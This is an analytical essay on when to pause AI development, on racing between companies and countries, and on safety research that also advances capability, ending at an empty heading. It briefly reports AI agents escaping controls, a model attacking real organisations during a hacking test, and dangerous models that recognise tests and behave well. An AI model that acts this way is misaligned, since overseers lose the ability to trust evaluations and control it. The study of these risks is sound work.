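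A ceiling on monthly hazard can rule out the timing that minimizes total risk. In the last row's case, no 12-month pause of this kind meets the ceiling of 0.0492. With a looser ceiling of 0.15, only pauses starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet it. Research from an earlier pause would have faded too much to protect the final models, and before a later pause began, the developer would already have exceeded the ceiling.

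### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist. They will all die eventually without such AI, so he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

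Bostrom's models often favor reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom's results differ from Gan's partly because he allows a later pause to be more productive, and partly because he counts the benefits people miss during a delay, while Gan's timing comparison includes only the risk.

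A rough calculation shows how much this second difference matters. Suppose that 1 percent of people die in each year of delay, that the technology would have saved all of them, and that a death from delay is as bad as a death in a catastrophe. A year's pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. In Gan's scenario, with full transfer of knowledge and no deadline, a first year of safety research lowers the risk by 60 points, a second by 12, a third by 1.4 and a fourth by less than 0.2. Someone who cared only about people alive today should still want to pause for about three years.

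That result depends on the assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. If research accomplished little, most of the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the danger. So whether the person-affecting view favors haste depends on how productive the research is. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted for discussion explicitly leaves out the view that puts reducing existential risk first. On that view, which gives weight to future generations, a fourth year could be worthwhile too.

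The two analyses also treat a late pause differently. Bostrom's late pause comes before full deployment, when few people would be using the model. Gan applies the full state hazard to any model the developer has reached, deployed or not. If keeping a model inside the company removes most of that hazard, a late pause looks much better than in Gan's results. The AI agents that escaped their controls inside OpenAI in 2026 suggest that we can't safely assume it does.

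### How long rivals allow

In Gan's model, the deadline represents a rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much Chinese progress relies on learning from American models and methods. Gan uses the one-year figure.

The choice matters a lot. The next table applies Gan's formulas to other deadlines, with the same ceiling, and gives productivity as a fraction of the assumed value.

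| Delay allowed | Productivity below which no rule works | Productivity at which learning first works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

If the rival will catch up in four months, learning first fails even if research is as productive as Gan assumes. The option to wait expires when the rival catches up, much as it does for Pindyck's firm when a competitor is about to enter its market, although that firm loses only profit.

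The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It also thinks a slowdown could sometimes lengthen the American lead, by leaving China less to copy and giving American companies time to protect their models from theft. Both are plausible, but speeding up again would mean abandoning the safety plan partway through, when the developer might have waited without finishing the research.

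An international agreement could extend the deadline by years or possibly decades, in the project's view. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government in July 2026 to prepare for one. IFP recommends that the United States and China develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance, to create "option value" for cooperation.

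In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He does accept slower progress, and proposes legislation that includes speed limits and controls on the pace of development. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, discusses why competing incentives could make even a slowdown unlikely.

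### The pressure to release first

Competition between companies can use up the time for learning before any foreign rival does. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies whose systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, because customers and software developers tend to stay with the system they know. Each would like to wait but fears the other will release just before it does.

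An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose quality starts at 0 and has a maximum of 1, each year of work closes 63 percent of the remaining gap, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Under Qi's formulas, a company with no competitor would release its system after 2.4 years, at a quality of 0.91. If there are two companies and the first to release gets 60 percent of the market, the first release comes after less than nine months, at a quality of 0.51. Qi has both companies release at that moment, but under the model's payoffs one of them would gain by waiting and selling a better product to the other 40 percent.

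Qi concludes that a mandatory delay makes AI less safe. The rule requires a company to announce that its system is finished, stop improving it, and wait a fixed period before release. Qi finds that companies respond by announcing earlier, so the system comes out on the same date as it would have without the rule, but with lower quality.

That conclusion does not follow from the payoffs in the model. If both companies face the same delay, the value of being first and of being second falls in the same proportion, so neither has a new reason to hurry. They would announce at the time they would otherwise have released, and the same system would come out later.

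The conclusion could be right when a company is racing against someone the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign developer. The company would have to stop improving its system earlier to release it on the same date as before. In the example, a three-month delay would lower the quality at release from 0.51 to 0.37. Letting companies fix problems during the wait would avoid this. Qi prefers a minimum standard of quality, which a company can't meet by freezing an unfinished system, although regulators would need to be able to measure quality.

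Qi also assumes that further development always reduces the harm a system can do, whereas in Gan's model it can make a system more dangerous. In that case, a pre-emption race is worse than Qi's model implies if companies hurry to build more capable systems as well as to release them. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind capabilities, a sign of the pressure to race. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone would not help anyone if rivals continued.

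### Letting others pay for the research

Even companies that are in no hurry may do too little safety research. Suppose a project would cost one of three developers 1 and save each of them 0.6 if they could all use the results. The three would save 1.8 in total, but a developer that paid for the project alone would lose 0.4, so each would prefer that another did the work. A catastrophe would also harm people outside these companies, so the benefit to society would be greater than 1.8.

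Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) study this problem over time in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Several players divide their effort between a safe activity and a risky one that may or may not be worthwhile, and all of them can see each other's results. The players experiment too little because each leaves some of the work to the others. They do better when they share the burden more evenly. Experiments in the model can harm only the experimenter, so the result fits safety research better than it fits the release of a dangerous system.

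Developers may also delay releases so that a competitor's customers discover the problems first. This incentive works against the pressure to release early, and which of the two is stronger depends on how much of the market the first company to release can keep. Neither incentive gives developers a reason to do more safety research.

Amodei hopes competition can help, arguing that when Anthropic publishes safety methods or adopts responsible practices, other companies copy them, partly to attract employees who care about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to stay in front also induces others to race, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei acknowledges the tension but says an example is less powerful from a company that isn't leading. Copying would spread existing knowledge but would not pay for new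 research.

A rule that applies to every developer deals with the problem more directly. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring each company to use at least a set share of its compute, perhaps 25 percent, for safety research and to publish the results, so that no company could save money by leaving the work to others. The publication requirement is mainly meant to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research, since competitors would benefit from it too. The project concedes that companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make the research less relevant to the systems they are building.

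## Safety research that also makes AI more capable

In Gan's model of a pause, safety research only lowers the hazard. In reality, some safety research also helps developers build stronger systems, a side effect called a capability spillover. Safety research is dual-use if it has a spillover or if its findings could help people do harm. If the spillover is large enough, a month of research can leave the world in more danger than a month without research.

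### A safety method that became a product

Training from human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula.

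OpenAI later used the method on language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The trained models also made things up less often. For the largest of them, this training took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

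The method made models better behaved and much easier to sell. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and set off a wave of investment in AI.

Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the research had sped up AI only a little, because developers could have gained most of the benefit in simpler ways, such as training models on good examples. He also argued that if nobody had made the models useful, their abilities would have built up unnoticed and changed the world more abruptly later. Critics replied that ChatGPT had started a commercial race. The two sides mostly disagree about what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe.

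### Tools that speed up all research

An AI agent that writes code for a test of honesty can also write code for training the next model. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can get done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

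METR spent eleven weeks on its November assessment of Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks are rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Including other developers' models lowers that figure to 1.4.

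METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

If AI made all research twice as fast, each new level of capability would arrive in half the time, and safety researchers would still do the same amount of work before it arrived. But some learning, such as watching how people use a model, takes time however fast researchers work. In Gan's scenario, half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. If that half did not speed up, developers would reach each level with only three quarters of the knowledge they would otherwise have had.

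### Flaws that attackers could use

Anthropic began Project Glasswing to protect software, but a list of unfixed flaws would be just as useful to an attacker. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding such flaws, language models' success rate rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

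Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. On November 2, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings, most of them unconfirmed, and 15 fixes (VulnCheck, 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*).

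The gap exists partly because people have to check what the models find. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It has since shifted some of the checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

The ledger probably understates the number of fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 629 confirmed patches by the end of November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

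So far, attackers seem to have gained little. VulnCheck, a security company critical of the project, traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Still, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and an attacker could use the finding immediately.

### When the spillover cancels the protection

Whether dual-use research is worth doing depends on how much it protects and how far it advances capability. The formula below is an illustration, not a published model:

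hazard = *h*₀ × exp(*cF* − *S*)

Here *F* is capability, which runs from 0 to 1, and *S* is safety knowledge. The constant *h*₀ is the starting hazard, before anyone has learned anything, and *c* sets how steeply the hazard rises with capability. If *c* is 4 and nobody learns anything, the hazard grows about 55-fold as capability rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a month of research adds *a* to safety knowledge and *k* to capability. The logarithm of the hazard then changes by *ck* − *a*, so the research lowers the hazard only if *k* is less than *a*/*c*. With *a* = 0.24 and *c* = 4, the benefit disappears at *k* = 0.06, or 6 percent of the capability range.

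Other developers might have made part of the same advance anyway, and that part does not count against the research. If half of the advance would have happened regardless, the benefit disappears only at *k* = 0.12.

| Capability gained from a month of research (*k*) | Change in hazard if nobody else would have made the advance | Change in hazard if half would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −21% | −21% |
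| 0.03 | −11% | −16% |
| 0.06 | 0% | −11% |
| 0.09 | +13% | −6% |
| 0.12 | +27% | 0% |

The same allowance applies to safety knowledge. If other researchers would also have made half of the safety findings, the benefit again disappears at 0.06. People who defend a project by saying that its capability advance was coming anyway therefore need a reason to think that others would not have made the safety findings too.

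Gan's scenario allows a rough estimate of how large a spillover must be to do net harm. Between the first and last models, the state hazard rises from about 0.002 to 2.82 a month, which would make *c* about 7 if the rise were exponential. At the usual share of computing power, a month of dedicated safety research adds about 0.043 to *S*. The spillover cancels this gain when *k* is about 0.006. That is half a month's progress in capability early in the scenario, but only half a day's by the end, when AI is doing much of the research. By this measure, a discovery that would have been harmless at the start could outweigh a month of safety work near the end.

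The formula leaves out several harms. It covers state hazard but not step hazard, the risk of moving to a stronger system. A spillover leads developers to move sooner, when they know less about how to do it safely.

It also leaves out the time that other safety researchers lose. If capability normally advances by 0.05 a month, a spillover of 0.03 brings every later system forward by about 18 days, so those researchers have that much less time to prepare for each one.

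The effect also depends on who receives the spillover. Suppose three developers are equally dangerous, and one of them carries out research with *a* = 0.24 and *k* = 0.03. If that developer keeps the capability advance to itself and shares the safety findings, the total hazard falls by 18 percent. If the capability advance leaks to the other two but the safety findings do not, the total hazard rises by 5 percent.

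Finally, the formula counts every finding as protection, although research sometimes uncovers a danger that nobody had considered.

### What a regulator can afford

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines how a regulator should pay for more safety research when it doesn't know whether that research also makes AI more capable. He uses the same 18-month scenario as in his work on pauses, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk.

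The regulator tries to minimize the risk within two limits: the same 12-month deadline as before and a cap on how much service customers lose. In the main case, the cap is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

Taking the computing power from customers raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent and lowers the risk to 57.7 percent. Doing more of the safety work early, when models are weaker and customers value each chip less, lowers the risk to 51 percent.

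Taking the computing power from capability research instead slows the developer down, so more safety knowledge accumulates before each new level. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips they will get when capability research ends. Gan finds that less is lost by taking it from capability research if customers would have less than 63.5 percent of all computing power once that research ends.

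The answer also depends on how much computing power capability research already uses. When its share is above 64 percent, slowing it causes so little delay that extra safety research should take computing power from it in any case. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to purposes other than serving paying customers, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing. Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the computing power for extra safety research from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

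Gan then supposes that the regulator must fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities. In some, research is less productive or its findings carry over poorly to stronger models. In others, danger continues after the 18 months, or safety research also advances capability. For each possibility, he compares the risk under the fixed rule with the risk under the best rule for a regulator who knew the truth. The difference is the regulator's regret, and the regulator chooses the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest.

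In the ten cases without spillovers, the regret is never more than 0.28 percentage points. With spillovers, it reaches 5.9 points in the main case. That regret would disappear if the regulator could find out in advance whether spillovers exist, but finding out whether safety research is productive would not reduce it.

This affects whether a government should wait for better evidence before setting such a rule. In Gan's model, evidence about productivity is hardly worth waiting for, because the best division of computing power is nearly the same whatever the evidence shows. Evidence about spillovers, however, could be worth a delay.

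But Gan takes the permitted loss to customers as given. A government still deciding how much its citizens should give up for safety needs to know how productive the research is. A rule with low regret can also leave a high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the fixed rule leaves a 96.75 percent chance of catastrophe, and even a perfectly informed regulator could do no better with fixed shares.

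Spillovers matter more than productivity because they change how much customers lose under the rule. Gan assumes that each chip used for safety research does a fifth as much for capability as a chip used for capability research. Moving chips from customers to safety then brings customers better models slightly sooner, which partly offsets their loss. A regulator who knows this can justify moving more chips.

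In Gan's model, a spillover surprisingly lowers the risk if the regulator knows about it. The fixed rule leaves a risk of about 58 percent with or without a spillover, but a regulator who knew about the spillover could lower this to about 53 percent by spending the savings on more safety research.

That result depends on generous assumptions. The danger in this case ends when the developer reaches the last milestone, so arriving sooner shortens the dangerous period. The developer also keeps the spillover to itself, so no rival gets stronger.

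Gan's formula also implies that capability could advance substantially during a pause. At the usual 5 percent share of computing power, safety research contributes only about 1 percent of the speed of capability progress. But capability research has diminishing returns, so a developer that does none of it gains a great deal from a small amount of substitute work. If the formula still holds when all computing power goes to safety research, as in the year of learning first, capability would advance at 63 percent of its full speed. In 12 months, the developer would make as much progress as in about eight months without a pause.

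Gan did not test an allocation that extreme, and the one-fifth figure is his assumption. Even so, a regulator who wants to keep capability from increasing during a pause would need to limit both how many chips developers give to safety research and what they do with the results.

### What researchers have measured

To apply any of this, someone would have to measure separately how much a piece of research adds to safety and how much it adds to capability. Ren and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* that this is hard. They combined language models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score and compared it with the same models' results on safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral judgment. A company could therefore have reported progress on safety just by training a larger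 model.

Other safety benchmarks did not follow capability in this way, so tests can be designed to measure something separate from it. But Ren and colleagues studied the tests rather than the research, and when scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability, that doesn't show that any safety project caused the rise.

Measurements from 2026 are more useful for judging the overall speed of progress than for judging safety research's contribution to it. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic includes everything that makes the models better and does not separate out that contribution. Its method also works best on tasks with clear answers, which much safety research lacks.

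Gan cites an estimate by Anthropic that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of 2026. The estimate relied on employees' best efforts to label their work. As part of an assessment, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

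### Whether spillovers defeat the purpose

People who think such research defeats its own purpose can argue that companies have a commercial reason to fund safety work that also improves their products, so the projects that get the most money may be those that add the most to capability. The benefit to capability is also easier to see than the benefit to safety. Ouyang and colleagues could count how many people preferred the new model's answers, but there is no way to measure how many catastrophes training from human feedback has prevented.

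Those who think spillovers are worth accepting argue that the capability is coming anyway. The best evidence comes from software flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that when one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic's ledger listed two of its findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 by November. VulnCheck had warned that this would happen, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

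However, this argument is unusually strong for flaws in existing software, because they are already there for anyone to find. A rival may take years to think of a new training method, or only a few weeks. METR's findings make long delays seem less likely, since faster research shortens the wait for every discovery. But bringing an advance forward by a few months still does some harm if those months would have gone into safety work.

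Faster technological progress can also lower total risk when standing still is dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show in work cited by Gan. A spillover that shortens a dangerous period would then be welcome, but it would be harmful if the next period were even more dangerous, as many people fear it would be with more capable AI.

Most safety research is probably not self-defeating at its present scale. If safety research uses around 5 percent of computing power and capability research uses around half, the spillover from safety research is probably a small part of overall progress. The self-defeating view is more plausible for rare discoveries that change what every developer can do, as training from human feedback may have done. It is also more plausible for a pause in which safety research takes all the computing power, and for research in the last months before very powerful systems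 arrive.

### Choosing safer projects

In the formula above, research is worth doing when *a*/*k*, the ratio of protection to spillover, is greater than *c*. With *c* = 4, a project that adds 0.24 to safety and 0.03 to capability has a ratio of 8, so it is worth doing. If half the capability advance would have come anyway, a ratio above 2 is enough.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a similar approach in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They advised researchers to judge their work by whether it improves safety relative to general capability, and to avoid work that mainly improves both together. For example, methods for detecting when a model is misbehaving probably improve general capability less than methods for making it follow complicated instructions.

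In 2002, Nick Bostrom made the broader case for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. Gan describes moving computing power from capability research to safety research as a quantitative form of this approach.

Ratios are hard to estimate before the work is done, and researchers have an incentive to overestimate their own. A strict rule might also exclude important work. A project that adds 0.24 to safety and 0.03 to capability lowers the hazard by 11 percent, while one that adds 0.02 to safety and nothing to capability lowers it by only 2 percent, despite its perfect ratio. The ratio shows only whether a project does more good than harm. When good researchers' time is scarce, a funder should rank the projects that pass this test by the difference, *a* − *ck*.

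### Limiting publication

A developer can also do dual-use research and keep the dangerous part secret. In the example with three developers, sharing the safety findings while holding back the capability advance gave the best result. This works only when the two can be separated. Publishing a method for making a model follow its instructions more reliably, for example, shares both the safety finding and the capability advance.

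Anthropic may have limited the spillover in this way when it removed evidence from METR's assessment, but the removal also left the public to rely on METR's judgment about how fast AI is improving. Governments need to know that pace when they decide whether to slow AI down. Companies can also cite the risk of helping rivals when they mainly want to protect a commercial advantage.

The AI Futures Project wants to require companies to publish their safety research, partly so that they will hesitate to pass off capability work as safety work. Secrecy removes that check, but a regulator could read the unpublished results instead if it had staff able to judge them.

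Keeping a finding secret becomes less useful as others discover it, so Anthropic is shortening the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. From January 2027, serious flaws will stay private for 30 days instead of 90, and others for 45. The old period was based on two assumptions that Anthropic thinks are no longer true: that people would repair software at human speed, and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon.

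Keeping a software flaw private mainly leaves users unaware of the danger if attackers are about to find it anyway, but publishing early helps attackers who would not have found it soon. The right time to wait before publishing therefore depends on how quickly others rediscover flaws compared with how quickly maintainers repair them. AI seems to have sped up discovery more than repair so far, which makes both secrecy and publication riskier. Anthropic tries to reduce these risks by sending a patch with its report where possible, and it allows more time for flaws in systems that nobody can repair quickly, such as critical infrastructure.

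### Directing the money

Governments can pay for research that improves safety a lot relative to how much it adds to AI's capabilities, which companies have less reason to fund. They can also try to steer research from one kind of AI to another that seems less dangerous. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that this second approach is less clearly right than it seems.

Nuclear power is one of his examples of how research can become stuck on one path. Heavy-water reactors initially cost less to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, and companies built on that experience when they began generating electricity for the public. Light-water reactors improved while other designs fell behind, and by the time safety became a major concern, switching was expensive.

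Gans shows that a government may sometimes do better to "double down" on the leading technology, even if it is harmful, than to spread research over several. Suppose each successful round of research raises a technology's benefit by 1, and its harm, if it has any, is 1.5. The leading technology has had one successful round and has turned out to be harmful, so using it gives a net loss of 0.5. A second successful round would raise its benefit to 2, giving a net gain of 0.5.

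The same effort could instead produce a first version of an alternative, with a benefit of 1. But nobody has used it, so nobody knows whether it is harmful too. If its chance of being harmful is *μ*, using it is worth 1 − 1.5*μ* on average. When *μ* is more than one in three, improving the harmful technology is better. These numbers are invented, but they fit the assumptions of Gans's model, in which, again, people learn about harm only through use.

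Doubling down makes sense in this example because the harm stays at 1.5 while the benefit grows. Some harms of AI may stay fixed in this way, such as disruption to schools or offices. But the danger of losing control of AI grows with capability, and another round of research on the leading systems could make them much more dangerous. This strengthens the case for paying to develop a safer alternative, although the government still has to find out whether the alternative is safer, preferably before anyone uses it widely.

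Gans also finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than banning a technology or research on it. Liability gives researchers a reason to consider possible harm when they choose projects, and it leaves them free to change course when they learn more. Like a charge for actual harm, though, liability is weak against catastrophes.

A rule that sets aside computing power for safety avoids that problem, but someone has to check how the chips are used. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. According to Gan, the agreement sets no amount of computing power for safety research. To enforce such an amount, auditors would have to check how much each company uses for safety research and whether that research also advances capability. Anthropic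 says in its filing that it plans and assesses its computing power as a whole rather than by individual workload, so at least one leading company does not yet keep the records auditors would need.

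## When research adds uncertainty and options go unused

Safety research can be wasted even if it doesn't advance AI capabilities. It is useful only if it leaves people better informed and someone stops when the findings are bad.

A single result can leave people less certain than before. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI model is dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The test would raise an alarm for 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the probability of danger is 80 out of 170, or 47 percent, which is close to even odds.

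Variance is a common measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "yes". It is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chances are even. In the example, the variance starts at 0.09 and rises to 0.25 after an alarm. Without an alarm, the probability of danger falls to 2.4 percent and the variance to 0.02.

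Before running the test, the investigators can expect an alarm 17 percent of the time, so the average variance afterwards is

0.17 × 0.249 + 0.83 × 0.024 = 0.06.

The variance that remains after the test averages 0.062, which is lower than the starting variance of 0.09. This average can never be higher than the starting variance, because the starting variance always equals the average remaining variance plus the variance of the revised probabilities (here 0.028), which can't be negative. People who trust their own description of a test therefore can't expect it to make them more uncertain about a fixed fact, although an unlucky result may do so.

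The uncertainty after an alarm is also usually temporary. On average, a second, independent test with the same error rates would halve the variance, from 0.25 to 0.125.

### How uncertainty can last

This result assumes that the fact stays the same, that the investigators have considered every possibility, and that they know how reliable the test is. AI research can violate each of these assumptions.

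When research produces a new model, it changes the fact being studied. Tests may lower the estimated probability that one model is dangerous to 2.4 percent, but some of that knowledge stops applying when the developer trains a stronger model. For example, Anthropic (2026), in announcing its revised safety policy, describes a large trial of laboratory work that it supported to find out whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

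Research can also reveal a danger that nobody had considered. People assign no probability to such a danger, so the variance they calculate beforehand is too low. Anthropic's policy had no category for AI systems that sabotage the training of their successors until February 2026. The same revision removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing. Five months later, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked real organizations during a test of its hacking abilities.

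The most troubling case is a test that is less reliable than people think. Suppose dangerous models recognize the test and behave well, so they set off alarms only 10 percent of the time, as harmless models do. The test provides no information. But investigators who still believe it detects 80 percent of dangerous models will lower their estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 0.12 percent after three tests without an alarm. Their uncertainty almost disappears, although the danger hasn't changed. If someone then discovers the flaw, the estimate has to return to at least 10 percent.

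Climate researchers use the term "negative learning" for cases where new technical information moves scientific opinion away from what later turns out to be the right answer. The ozone layer is one of their examples. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Research Council lowered its estimate of how much ozone industrial chemicals would eventually destroy, from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The models behind the estimates had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

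Someone waiting for the estimates to settle might have decided in 1984 that it was safe to stop worrying. A long series of direct measurements in Antarctica, which did not depend on the models, corrected the mistake. This suggests that for AI, agreement between methods that would fail for different reasons should count for more than a run of reassuring results from one kind of test.

### Projects that nobody can prove have failed

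If each discovery raises new questions, there may never be a clear time to stop. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that in that case a series of investments is not an option. An option is valuable because it can be abandoned, and the classic models assume that abandoning it is easy.

A financial option, such as the right to buy a share at a fixed price, has an expiry date and a market price that its owner can't influence. On that date, the owner can see whether using the option would make money. A company developing a technology has no fixed date or independent price. It learns by acting, and its actions change its goals.

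Such a company can prove that a project has succeeded but not that it has failed. If engineers miss a target, this shows only that they couldn't reach it with the time and money they had. They might succeed with more, or customers in another market might want what they have already built. The company then has reasons to continue that played no part in its decision to start.

People inside the company also have different interests. An executive with many projects can easily drop one, but that project's manager may lose their career over it. Managers at one technology company called projects "death row" when the company had formally decided to end them but they kept getting reprieves.

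Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the project's goals, deadlines and grounds for abandonment at the start. They accept that a company that follows strict rules will sometimes close a project that has just discovered something valuable.

Their argument applies to both sides of the debate about AI. A developer that has promised to stop if its safety methods fail can always say that the methods need more work. A government that pauses AI "until it is safe" also has no clear time to end the pause, because no series of tests can prove that a model has no dangerous tendencies.

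McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that rules fixed at the start assume people will learn nothing that should change them. They imagine an expedition that sails up an unknown river to look for gold. It finds the gold closer to the coast than expected, so the owners build a railroad instead of relying on boats. A strict rule about the river journey would not have helped. McGrath and colleagues think that companies' choices to change a project's size or direction have option value too.

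They add that companies have other ways to end bad projects. From earlier research, they list publicly announcing a spending limit, making failure less threatening to those responsible, and having people who didn't start a project evaluate it. McGrath advised a company that was planning a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth. The team switched to small projects for paying customers, and the company later closed the venture and gave the work to an existing unit. This is one consultant's account of her own client, but it shows that a project can change direction and still end.

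In their rejoinder, Adner and Levinthal stood by the tradeoff in their original article, that a project is harder to stop the freer it is to change its goals. Both sides have a point when a company risks only its own money. If managers keep changing the goals of a failing project, the shareholders lose. The reply is weaker when the project endangers other people, because those who change the goals may gain from continuing while others bear much of the risk.

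### When flexibility does worse than commitment

Later researchers studied what happens when managers can't tell how well a project is going. In *Real Real Options*, Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2014) argue that the standard theory overstates the value companies can get from flexibility, which may be why few of them use it. In the published version, *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* (2018), they distinguish uncertainty about a project's future value from uncertainty about its current value. They find that greater uncertainty can lower the value of an option, and that committing to a course can be better than staying flexible.

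An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A project will either gain 3 or lose 1, with equal probability, so a company that commits to it expects to gain 1. A company that first receives a perfect report, and continues only if the news is good, expects 1.5. If the report is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, whichever outcome is coming, a company that follows it expects

1.5 − 2*e*.

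At *e* = 0.3 this is 0.9, which is less than the company would get by committing. It stops too many good projects and continues too many bad ones.

A company that knew how unreliable the report was would ignore it and still expect 1. The loss comes from trusting the report too much, so it is consistent with Fisher and Hanemann's point that information never harms a planner who is free to ignore it. If a project would do harm on average and the available tests are poor, it is better to commit to not starting, so this result doesn't favor going ahead in general.

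### The pause on gain-of-function research

Governments and companies have tried to keep the option to stop dangerous research. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. These experiments might make a virus deadlier or help it spread through the air between mammals. Accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories had caused alarm that summer.

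The government promised to keep the pause until it had reviewed the risks and adopted a new policy. The review did not depend on the paused experiments. The company Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board made recommendations in 2016. In December 2017, 38 months after the pause began, the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects individually, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause.

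The government could use this option because it controlled the money. It could halt federally funded work without first proving that an experiment would cause a pandemic, and it could let the work resume later. The government also paid for learning during the pause instead of just waiting.

But the government never specified what level of risk would end the pause or make it permanent. Officials could end it by completing a review process, almost regardless of what the review found. Gryphon had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the absolute risk with much confidence, so it mainly compared the risks of different experiments. NIH also exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had initially stopped. Some exemptions may have been sensible, since research on a dangerous virus can also help people prepare for it, but NIH funded the projects it was exempting.

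The same problem continued under the new system. Funding agencies decided which proposals to send to the review panel, and only a handful reached it. The first pause had preserved the option to stop funding but had not settled when to use it. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

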